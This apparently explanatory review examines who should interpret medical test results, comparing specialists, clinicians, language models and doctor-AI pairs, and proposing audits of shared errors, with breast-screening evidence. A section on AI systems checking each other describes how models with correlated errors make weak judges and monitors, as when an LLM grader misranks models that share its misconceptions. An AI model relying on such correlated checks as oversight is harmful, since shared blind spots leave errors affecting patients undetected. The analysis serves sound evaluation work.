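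### Laboratory results and expert teams

Laposata's case for expert interpretation relies partly on a survey of doctors at his own hospital. In *"Pre-pre" and "post-post" analytical error*, Laposata and Dighe (2007) report that about 75% of work-ups for clotting disorders would have involved some misinterpretation if the laboratory had sent the results without an expert's explanation.

This is weak evidence for such a large number. The survey asked doctors what they thought would have happened without the explanation, and nobody compared doctors who had it with doctors who didn't. "Some level" of misinterpretation could include slips that would not have changed the treatment. Clotting panels are among the hardest laboratory results to read, so the figure can't be applied to a routine blood count. The people who reported the figure also ran the service that provided the explanations.

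Surveys of ordinary practice give much lower figures. Vanker and Faull (2017), in *Laboratory test result interpretation for primary care doctors in South Africa*, estimated that doctors had trouble interpreting results in 17% of diagnostic encounters. Only 552 of the 7,800 doctors they contacted replied, and a doctor who confidently misreads a result won't report trouble. The most common complaints were late results (51% of respondents) and difficulty finding earlier ones (37%), neither of which an expert reader would solve.

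Malpractice claims are a different kind of evidence because they start from errors that someone has already identified. Epner and Astion, in *Focusing on Test Ordering Practices to Cut Diagnostic Errors*, cite a review of 307 outpatient cases. Failure to order the right test contributed to 55% of them, misinterpretation of a test to 37%, and a badly performed test to 8%. Claims are not a fair sample of all errors, since people rarely sue over minor harm. Still, the difference between 37% and 8% suggests that interpreting tests deserves more attention than performing them.

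Laposata's answer is the *diagnostic management team*, a group of experts who choose the tests and explain the results in one field, such as clotting. In an interview with Shinkman (2017), he says the team meets every day. A trainee searches the patient's record for relevant facts and drafts an interpretation, which the expert corrects before it goes into the record. In *How can a diagnostic management team improve patient care and save money?*, Laposata adds that doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center could ask the team to investigate an abnormal screening test or a symptom without naming the tests they wanted.

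The trainee's search matters because a specialist usually knows more about the test than about the patient. The team gives the specialist the patient's history, which takes someone's time for every case.

Laposata credits the teams with saving more than $800,000 on unnecessary blood cancer tests and shortening hospital stays for people with blood clots in the lungs, but describes no comparison group for either result. When Shinkman asked for success stories, Laposata cited "virtually every case I have ever signed out", more than 50,000 in total. A service that counts nearly every case as a success has not measured its errors. The idea is plausible, and the claims data support the need for it, but a hospital should test its own team on cases with known outcomes.

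### Heart tracings and images

Researchers have compared human readers in different roles most extensively for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. A 2020 review by Cook and colleagues, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants.

| Readers | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|
| Medical students | 42% |
| Residents (doctors in specialist training) | 56% |
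| Practising physicians | 69% |
| Cardiologists and cardiology trainees | 75% |

Accuracy rises with training, but these groups did not all read the same tracings. JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?* notes that most of the tests were improvised, had about ten questions and used expert consensus as the right answer. According to *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*, accuracy in individual studies ranged from 4% to 95%. The 33-point gap between students and cardiologists is probably real, but with so much variation, the six-point gap between practising physicians and cardiologists could come from differences in the tests.

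The table also shows that even the most accurate human role can be unreliable. If cardiologists misread a quarter of difficult tracings, sending every tracing to a cardiologist would still leave many errors. Training also helps, with median accuracy afterwards at 67%, close to the figure for practising physicians.

A job title can also be a poor guide to who has trained for a particular task. In Britain, radiographers (the staff who take the images) can qualify to report on some of them. A hospital comparing radiographers with radiologists should test people trained to report the same kind of image, since not all radiographers report images.

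### From a result to a probability

To interpret a tracing or an X-ray, a clinician has to read it correctly and also judge how likely the disease is in this patient. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 US primary care practitioners to estimate that likelihood in four common situations. An expert panel derived the correct ranges from published studies. The table gives the practitioners' median estimates, with the panel's ranges in brackets.

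| Possible disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, in a man with no pain or difficulty urinating | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

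The practitioners overestimated the risk in every cell. The differences by seniority were small compared with the errors. After a positive mammogram, for example, the median estimate was 50% among fully qualified physicians and 60% among residents.

Because the survey asked for estimates before and after each test, it shows where the errors began. A positive chest X-ray should multiply the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6, and the typical practitioner multiplied them by about 4.8. The starting estimate was too high as well. Suppose the true chance before the X-ray was one in three, or odds of 1 to 2:

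| Starting chance | Odds multiplied by | Chance after a positive X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (correct) | 2.6 (correct) | About 57% |
| 33% (correct) | 4.8 (too high) | About 71% |
| 80% (too high) | 2.6 (correct) | About 91% |
| 80% (too high) | 4.8 (too high) | About 95% |

Correcting only the reading of the X-ray would lower the estimate from 95% to 91%, while correcting only the starting estimate would lower it to 71%. A more accurate reader of X-rays would therefore have helped these practitioners little. A more accurate reader would have helped a lot with exercise stress tests, which look for poor blood supply to the heart, because the typical practitioner multiplied the odds by 21 when the right figure was between 2 and 2.7.

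Practitioners may make better decisions than their probability estimates suggest. Some told the researchers that they don't think in probabilities, and none could examine the imaginary patients. Treating a disease that is probably absent can also be sensible if missing it would be dangerous. That might excuse the 73% who would give antibiotics for pneumonia after a clear X-ray, but it less easily excuses the 71% who would give them for bacteria in the urine of a man with no symptoms of infection beyond a foul smell. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found the same overestimation in all six scenarios given to 414 doctors in Istanbul, so the problem isn't unique to American training.

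### Doctors, AI systems and doctors with AI

Early language models diagnosed written cases about as well as non-specialist doctors. Osaka Metropolitan University describes a review of 83 studies from June 2018 to June 2024 in which the models averaged 52.1% accuracy, within a percentage point of non-specialists.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of doctors working with a model. At the end of 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Graders who did not know who had written each answer gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

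The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In that last result, "GPT-4 alone" included some skilled human help, because the researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own. Clinicians had also already gathered and summarised the facts of each case. The scoring gave no points for absent answers, which may favour a model that writes down every relevant finding over a busy physician who writes down only the important ones. Goh and colleagues warn against taking the result as support for diagnosis without a physician. But it does show that giving doctors access to a strong model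 doesn't guarantee that they will benefit from it.

Results were better when physicians were planning a patient's care. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

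Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, tried to pool this kind of evidence and found only ten peer-reviewed studies published by June 2025. Only two could be combined to estimate accuracy. Doctors with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is almost useless. Two studies with broader scores gave a clearer average gain of 4.9 percentage points, but a new study's result would still be expected to fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. The models improved the quality of clinical documents, but 26% to 36% of them contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors with the model did not always do better than the model alone.

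Newer models have been stronger on their own. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested a model from OpenAI's o1 series, first released in 2024, on the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. The model and two experienced physicians gave second opinions at three stages, from arrival to admission. The model had only the limited information available to the physicians at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Two other doctors scored the answers without knowing who had given them, according to JMIR.

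The gap between the model and the two physicians was largest on arrival, when the records contained the least information. epocrates reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), compared with 50.0% (38) and 55.3% (42) for the physicians. This comparison is fairer than most because it used real, untidy records and gave everyone the same ones. However, two physicians can't represent a profession, and a doctor giving a second opinion from a record can't see how ill the patient looks.

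*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) compared eight physicians in Poland with five AI systems on 150 invented primary care cases. Each had to collect the facts as well as interpret them, questioning a simulated patient before naming a diagnosis and proposing tests and treatment, which physicians rated.

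| Reader | Correct diagnosis first | Tests (out of 100) | Treatment (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82% | 89 | 84 |
| Kimi K3 | 79% | 86 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74% | 90 | 87 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 71% | 81 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67% | 72 | 63 |
| Physicians | 57% | 67 | 61 |

Doctorina is a commercial product built on other language models, and most of the researchers work for its maker. Raters also judged the four general models separately from Doctorina and the physicians, so small differences between the AI systems mean little. But the general models also did better than the physicians, and Doctorina's maker had no obvious reason to favour these competitors. The use of simulated patients is a more serious limitation, because in the Oxford chatbot experiment they did not reliably predict how real people did.

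An AI system may also give different answers to the same case. When the researchers ran Doctorina twice, it was right once and wrong once in 15% of cases, so a hospital should test any AI reader more than once.

All four general models have successors, which will probably do even better. Stanford Medicine (2026) cautions that many claims of "superhuman" performance rest on narrow benchmarks, but the more realistic tests now show similar results. The best models diagnose written cases more accurately than general physicians working alone. The evidence on physicians using these models is less current, because the controlled trials above tested GPT-4.

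### Why the best reader may not be the best decider

People with the same scan can need different care, as with the 90-year-old lawyer's lung nodule. So even if an AI system reads scans better than anyone else in the hospital, that alone doesn't mean it should decide what happens to the patient.

Let *p* be the chance that a patient has a blood clot, *B* the net benefit of treating someone who has one, and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means when:

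*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

Suppose the benefit of giving blood thinners to a patient with a clot is nine times the harm of giving them to a patient without one. Doctors should then treat when the chance of a clot is above 10%. Blood thinners are much more dangerous for a patient whose stomach ulcer bled last week. If the harm to that patient is as large as the benefit, the threshold rises to 50%. When an AI system correctly puts the chance of a clot at 40% for both patients, only the one without the recent bleed should get the drug.

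The Polish cases suggest that skill in diagnosis and skill in treatment are only weakly related. In 23 cases, Doctorina got the diagnosis right but raters judged its testing or treatment plan less than good. In another 14, it got the diagnosis wrong but raters considered both plans good or excellent, perhaps because several diagnoses called for the same first steps.

Choosing the best performer for each step can also make the whole process worse. *Beyond autonomy*, a 2026 essay against AI doctors, cites a Stanford study in which a system assembled from the best individual AI agents had a diagnostic accuracy of 67.7%, compared with 77.4% for an alternative.

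### The case for moving interpretation

None of this shows that the treating clinician should interpret the result. The practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study had the facts of each case and still drew the wrong conclusions from them. If a specialist or an AI system interprets results more accurately, leaving interpretation to the clinician means accepting more mistakes.

Emanuel and his co-authors go further and argue that a doctor who corrects a better AI system is likely to make its results worse. According to Medical Economics, they rely on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together. Pairs outperformed both members when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also concluded from 52 clinical studies that AI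 can improve clinicians' performance but that the pair rarely outperforms both the clinician and the AI working alone. One suggested reason is that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to override software's advice even after learning that the software is more accurate.

The argument is strongest where the AI system's advantage is large and someone can check the result quickly. In a 2023 trial that the essay cites, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin dosing is a narrow task, and blood sugar readings soon show whether the dose was wrong, which is faster feedback than most diagnoses give.

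Most of the essay's other evidence comes from simulated cases, as its authors admit. According to epocrates, they also make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. An average over 106 experiments also can't rule out a better way of combining people and AI. Two authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

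### The case for keeping it with the treating clinician

The treating clinician can ask another question, examine the patient again and notice that a result doesn't fit. Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue more generally in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that AI systems learn from populations and so can't provide the certainty that a decision about one person often demands, which means clinical judgment has to fill the gap.

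But a clinician can't provide that certainty either, because doctors also generalise from earlier patients, and from far fewer of them. Morgan and colleagues' survey suggests that clinicians feel more certain than they should.

Toma and Yusupov's practical worries are harder to dismiss. They expect AI systems to fail on rare and unusual cases, which would have appeared least often in training. They cite a test in which five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, read a head CT scan and one mistook a blocked blood vessel for bleeding, which needs very different treatment. A single scan shows that such an error can happen but not how often. In the Polish study, physicians' accuracy fell from 64% on the simplest cases to 37% on the most complex, while Doctorina's barely changed. But the most complex group had only 15 cases, and complex cases aren't necessarily rare.

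They also warn that clinicians who stop reading routine cases will lose the skill they need for difficult ones. Emanuel and his co-authors expect the same loss of skill but draw the opposite conclusion, that doctors will become less useful as a check. Which side is right depends partly on whether a hospital still needs people who can read cases without the software, for instance when it fails or when a patient is unlike those in its training data.

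The treating clinician has a role because someone has to find out what the patient wants and what the record leaves out. This is a stronger reason than another common argument, that AI systems diagnose well but doctors are better at choosing treatment, which is the view in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026). The Polish ratings suggest the opposite, at least for first treatments of invented patients, who had no history with their doctor and little chance to object to a plan.

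### Dividing the interpretation

A hospital can hand over part of the interpretation and keep the rest. The most accurate reader can judge what the test shows, while the treating clinician contributes facts about the patient and decides with the patient what to do. This works only if the report includes the reader's assumptions.

In the earlier example of the patient with the bleeding ulcer, the AI system's report might give a 40% chance of a clot and state that the assumed chance before the scan was 10%. The scan has therefore multiplied the odds by six. The treating clinician knows that the patient had a clot two years ago, which is information the system didn't have. If that raises the starting chance to 25%, the chance after the scan becomes 67%. This is above the patient's threshold of 50%, so the balance now favours treatment.

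Practitioners estimated starting probabilities badly, so the clinician probably shouldn't guess the 25%. It would be safer to send the missing fact back to the specialist or the AI system, which can work out the new probability from data on similar patients.

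## Measuring whether people and AI make the same mistakes

A hospital may want a second reader to check whoever interprets a result first. The second reader can prevent a mistake only when the first is wrong and the second is right, so an AI system's accuracy alone doesn't show how useful it would be as a check. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points out that two systems can both be right 90% of the time, while one fails on the same cases as the hospital's doctors and the other catches the doctors' mistakes.

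*Error overlap* is the extent to which two readers are wrong on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure it before they adopt a language model. Clinicians first diagnose a set of the hospital's own cases without AI. A fixed version of the model then gets the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard chosen in advance. Every case falls into one of four groups, as in this invented audit of 1,000 cases:

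| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The model could correct at most 80 of the clinician's 95 errors, and it could mislead the clinician in the 60 cases that only the model got wrong. A clinician who always knew when to follow the model would make 15 errors, and one who always followed it would make 75. A clinician who accepted half of the good corrections and half of the bad ones would make 95 − 40 + 30 = 85 errors, only ten fewer than without the model. The audit doesn't show which of these would happen, because the clinicians work without seeing the model's answers. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend repeating it with clinicians who use the model.

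### Comparing overlap with chance

Two readers will sometimes be wrong on the same case by coincidence. If their errors are independent, meaning that one reader's mistake says nothing about whether the other is wrong, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their error rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

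chance that both are wrong = (first error rate × second error rate) + covariance of their errors

The covariance is positive if the readers tend to fail on the same cases, zero if their errors are independent, and negative if they tend to fail on different cases. In the example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%:

0.095 × 0.075 = 0.0071, or 0.71%

Both were actually wrong in 1.5% of cases, which is 2.1 times as many. The covariance is the difference, 0.0150 − 0.0071 = 0.0079. Dividing it by the spread of each reader's errors gives a correlation, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that the two readers fail on exactly the same cases:

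0.0079 ÷ √(0.095 × 0.905 × 0.075 × 0.925) = 0.10

Both "2.1 times" and "0.10" describe the same 15 cases, although the first sounds alarming and the second negligible. Counting the errors that the model could correct may be clearer. If the errors were independent, the model would be right on about 88 of the clinician's 95 mistakes. It is right on 80, so the overlap means about eight fewer possible corrections.

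How often the readers agree reveals very little about whether they make the same mistakes. In the example, they are both right or both wrong in 86% of cases, but independent readers with the same error rates would match in 84%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) explains that accurate readers often match because both are usually right, so a measure of overlap has to subtract the agreement expected by chance.

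Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reject a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. This ratio measures independence, which isn't the same as safety. Suppose a much worse model is wrong in 30% of cases, independently of the clinician. The model and clinician would both be wrong in the same 2.85% of cases, nearly twice as many as in the example, yet the model would pass because its ratio is 1. The audit therefore also requires the model to be accurate enough, and sets a separate, stricter limit on shared errors that could cause serious harm.

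### Why 1,000 cases are too few

The verdict in the example is based on 15 shared errors. The 95% confidence interval for the shared error rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, or roughly 1.3 to 3.5 times the rate expected by chance. The whole interval is just above the 1.2 limit, so the model is rejected. With two fewer shared errors, the interval would have included the limit. Amoei and colleagues would then call the audit inconclusive, and the hospital would have to check more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

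It is much harder to show that a pair of readers is good enough. If the errors in the example were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would find about seven shared errors on average. The pair would pass only if the audit found two or fewer, so that the whole confidence interval fell below the limit, and this happens in only 3% of audits. With 20,000 cases, the average would be about 143 and the pair could pass with up to 145, but only 60% of audits would meet that threshold. An audit of 1,000 cases can therefore detect severe overlap but will almost never show that a pair's errors are close to independent.

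Serious errors are rarer still. If 1% of cases involve serious harm, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten such cases, which is too few to estimate how often the clinician and the model both fail on them. Software engineers have faced an extreme version of this problem. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be extremely rare, as in flight control, no practical amount of testing can establish that separately written programs fail independently.

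### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence also comes from software. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. For Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

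Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Different backgrounds didn't prevent shared mistakes. Versions from the two universities failed together, and the programmer with the most real-time experience made several of the same mistakes as the others.

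Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covers one small program and concludes only that voting may be less reliable than expected under the assumption of independence, not that it is useless.

### Doctors and language models

People and language models differ more than two programmers do, so their errors might overlap less. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted about 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers asked each model for its five most likely diagnoses in each case.

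Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed, depending on the model. The physicians' and models' errors were therefore not independent. The results imply that a physician and the model with the fewest misses both missed the diagnosis in about 24% of cases, compared with the 17% expected if their errors were independent. With a ratio of 1.4, the pair would fail the 1.2 rule.

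Yet combining one physician's list with one model's list gave better results than either alone. A physician who supplies a third of the diagnoses that a model misses is still useful, though independent errors would be better. A hospital that rejected every pair above 1.2 could lose this benefit, so it should also count how many errors the second reader could correct.

The four groups also don't show whether two wrong readers give the *same* wrong answer. When a physician and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they were less likely to choose the same one than two models were. If the wrong answers differ, the disagreement shows that someone has made a mistake. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recall a patient, two wrong readers always agree, so no disagreement reveals the mistake.

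These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors for physicians to correct. The platform's editors may also have chosen cases for their teaching value, leaving out many simple ones. A formula combined the lists, so no physician had to decide whether to believe the model.

### Radiologists and AI on mammograms

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, asked whether cancers that two radiologists had overlooked were also difficult for AI. They started with 729 cancers from the Australian screening programme for which two radiologists had read an earlier mammogram as normal. Experts re-examined the earlier images and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to action.

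Two AI models, GMIC and GLAM, did worse on these overlooked cancers than on the others. GMIC found 83.0% of the overlooked cancers and 89.5% of the others, and GLAM found 79.8% and 87.3%. Both also did worse when two radiologists disagreed about where the cancer was.

The study by Jiang and colleagues seems to show that people and AI have trouble with similar cancers, but not how many of the overlooked cancers AI would have caught earlier. They suggest, more or less, that it would have caught four in five. But GMIC also found about 89% of the cancers that the experts could not see on the earlier images even when they knew the diagnosis. This suggests that the models were given the later mammograms, on which radiologists had found the cancers too.

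A more direct test uses *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. HealthDay's *AI correctly localized almost one third of interval cancers* describes a study in which an AI system examined the earlier screening images of 224 women with such cancers. It correctly located 32.6% of these cancers, compared with 84.4% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening. The gap suggests that the AI system tends to miss the same cancers as radiologists, but it exaggerates the overlap because some interval cancers would not yet have been visible to anyone. The AI system could still locate some cancers that screening had missed.

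Overlap in false alarms is easier to count because healthy people are common. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* reports on 3,183 examinations with digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces images in layers. The AI system alone raised false alarms on 233 examinations, radiologists alone on 237, and both on another 71. If their false alarms were independent, both would have raised one on about 29 examinations, so the overlap was 2.4 times what chance would produce. Even so, the AI and the radiologists each raised more than three quarters of their false alarms alone.

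The readers could also be wrong about the same woman for different reasons. *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI* (Hall, 2025) reports that they had marked the same finding in only 46 of the 71 examinations. The AI system most often flagged harmless calcium deposits, while radiologists most often flagged masses. An audit that records only whether each reader recalled the patient would miss this difference, which matters if someone later has to decide whether the two readings support each other.

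Missed cancers also suggest that AI and radiologists have different weaknesses. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 26 cancers on which an AI system and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The cancers the AI system missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those radiologists missed. With so few cases, this only hints that AI may help find some larger cancers that people overlook.

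### What creates overlap

A person and an AI system can get the same cases wrong without having anything in common, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a fifth of cases are hard, and a clinician and a model each get 40% of the hard cases and 2% of the easy ones wrong. Their errors are independent among the hard cases and among the easy ones.

| | Share of cases | Each reader wrong | Both wrong |
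|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| Easy cases | 80% | 2% | 0.04% |
| All cases | 100% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would expect both readers to be wrong in 0.9% of cases (0.096 × 0.096), but would find three and a half times as many. Dividing the cases by difficulty would show that neither reader is copying the other. This is one reason to report an audit's results separately for different kinds of case. If a scan is blurred, adding another reader may do little good, but a better scan or a missing piece of the patient's history could help both readers.

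Nkansah and colleagues found the same pattern with 2026 models in the invented primary care cases from Poland. All five AI systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases. In seven of those eight, every physician who saw the case was also wrong, although physicians were right in 57% of cases overall. The sample is small, with only one or two physicians per case, and the shared errors could reflect disputable reference diagnoses rather than hard cases.

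Another cause is shared training material. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, and Amoei and colleagues warn that they may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. If textbooks describe a disease mainly as it appears in men, for example, both a doctor and a model may fail to recognise it in women. But a similar weakness doesn't prove that doctors and models fail on the same cases. Both can fixate on a first impression, but a doctor may do so because of a recent patient and a model because of the order of facts in its instructions.

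Overlap can also arise when one reader sees the other's answer and adopts its mistake. To separate this effect from the other two, an audit has to record each reader's answer before either sees the other's.

### Why two AI systems may be poor checks on each other

Having a second AI system check the first is cheaper than employing a person, but AI systems often share training data and methods, so they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was higher among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even when the accurate models came from different companies.

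A checker that shares a model's misconceptions will mark the resulting mistakes as correct. In an example from Goel and his co-authors, a large Qwen model graded two other models' answers without an answer key. It judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right only 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

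Buying the second system from another company may do little to prevent shared errors. In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. According to the formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest came from the models' individual error rates. A hospital choosing a second system to check the first should therefore consider how accurate it is as well as how much its errors differ from the first system's.

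Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A simple majority vote also gives the weakest model as much influence as the strongest. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, which gave more weight to better models, groups of models generally matched or beat the best single model. Two AI systems can therefore be better than one, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readers.

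### What the audit depends on

Nobody knows how much the mistakes of clinicians and AI overlap at a typical hospital. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit that sorts a hospital's own cases into the four groups for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model. Their proposal is conceptual, and the numbers in their example are invented. Results from written cases and old mammograms can give a hospital some idea of what to expect, but the overlap depends on the patients, the staff and the version of the model, so the hospital would need to repeat the audit when these change.

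The audit also needs a reference standard that does not share the mistakes it is meant to detect. If a panel of doctors decides the correct diagnosis by reading the same records, and has the same misconception as the clinician and the model, it will count their shared error as correct. Later evidence, such as a biopsy or what happened to the patient, is a safer standard.

Patients with a negative result rarely get a biopsy, so a mistake shared by the clinician and the model may be missing from the results. An audit therefore has to follow up at least a random sample of the patients both cleared. Mistakes in this group are the most expensive to find, because nearly all of these patients will turn out to be healthy.

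## Choosing a reading arrangement: evidence from breast screening

Breast screening programmes eventually learn about many of the cancers that every reader missed, because some of the women develop symptoms before their next appointment. This, along with the very large number of women screened, makes mammography unusually good for comparing ways of combining people and AI systems. European programmes usually rely on *double reading*, in which two people interpret each scan, so an AI system can take over part of the reading while a radiologist still sees every scan.

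In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues) followed 461,818 women through this process. For every 1,000 women, radiologists discussed about 118 cases, recalled 42 women and recommended a biopsy for ten, six of whom had breast cancer.

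A second reader substantially improves cancer detection. In Danish data from *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers. Double reading with *arbitration*, a further human review that settles whether to recall the woman, detected 73.9%, with almost no change in specificity. An arrangement that drops a reader has to make up that difference of about ten percentage points to detect as many cancers.

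However, interval cancers are an imperfect measure of reading mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37. More careful reading would probably have done little to help most of the other women.

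### Who does what

Hospitals have mostly used AI in radiology as an assistant that marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to look at alongside the scan. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol think this *assistive model* has disappointed. In an editorial summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they argue that radiologists don't know when to trust the software, so radiologists ignore some good advice and follow some bad advice.

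Rajpurkar and Topol prefer *role separation*, which gives people and AI systems different stages of the work or different cases. In the AI-first form, the software starts with tasks such as collecting the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first form, the radiologist interprets the scan, and the software then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. A programme can also divide the cases, so that software handles some alone, radiologists handle some alone, and both work on the rest.

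Five European studies have tested arrangements that fit these forms loosely:

| Study | What the AI system does | Closest form | Human reads per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI, Scotland | Prompts another look at scans that double reading cleared | Doctor first | 2,124 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Labels some scans normal; alerts a radiologist who clears a suspicious one | AI first for the labels, doctor first for the alerts | 2,000 |
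| MASAI, Sweden | Chooses one reader or two; marks suspicious areas | Divided cases, plus the assistive model | 1,155 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Reads every scan in place of one radiologist | None | 1,000 |
| Córdoba trial, Spain | Clears low-risk scans; assists with the rest | Divided cases, plus the assistive model | 728 |

Ordinary double reading takes 2,000 reads per 1,000 women. Most of these counts leave out discussions of disputed cases, and GEMINI's count includes each extra review as one read. ScreenTrustCAD doesn't fit any of the forms because the radiologist and the AI system do the same job on the same scan. The doctor-first label fits GEMINI and PRAIM only loosely, because their software checks the radiologist, while the software that goes second in the editorial mainly does paperwork.

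### Adding a check to double reading

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study that kept double reading unchanged and added an AI check. The researchers ran an AI system called Mia on the mammograms of 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen in 2023. The readers did not see Mia's output while they worked. If they cleared a scan that Mia would have recalled, two or three people reviewed the scan again.

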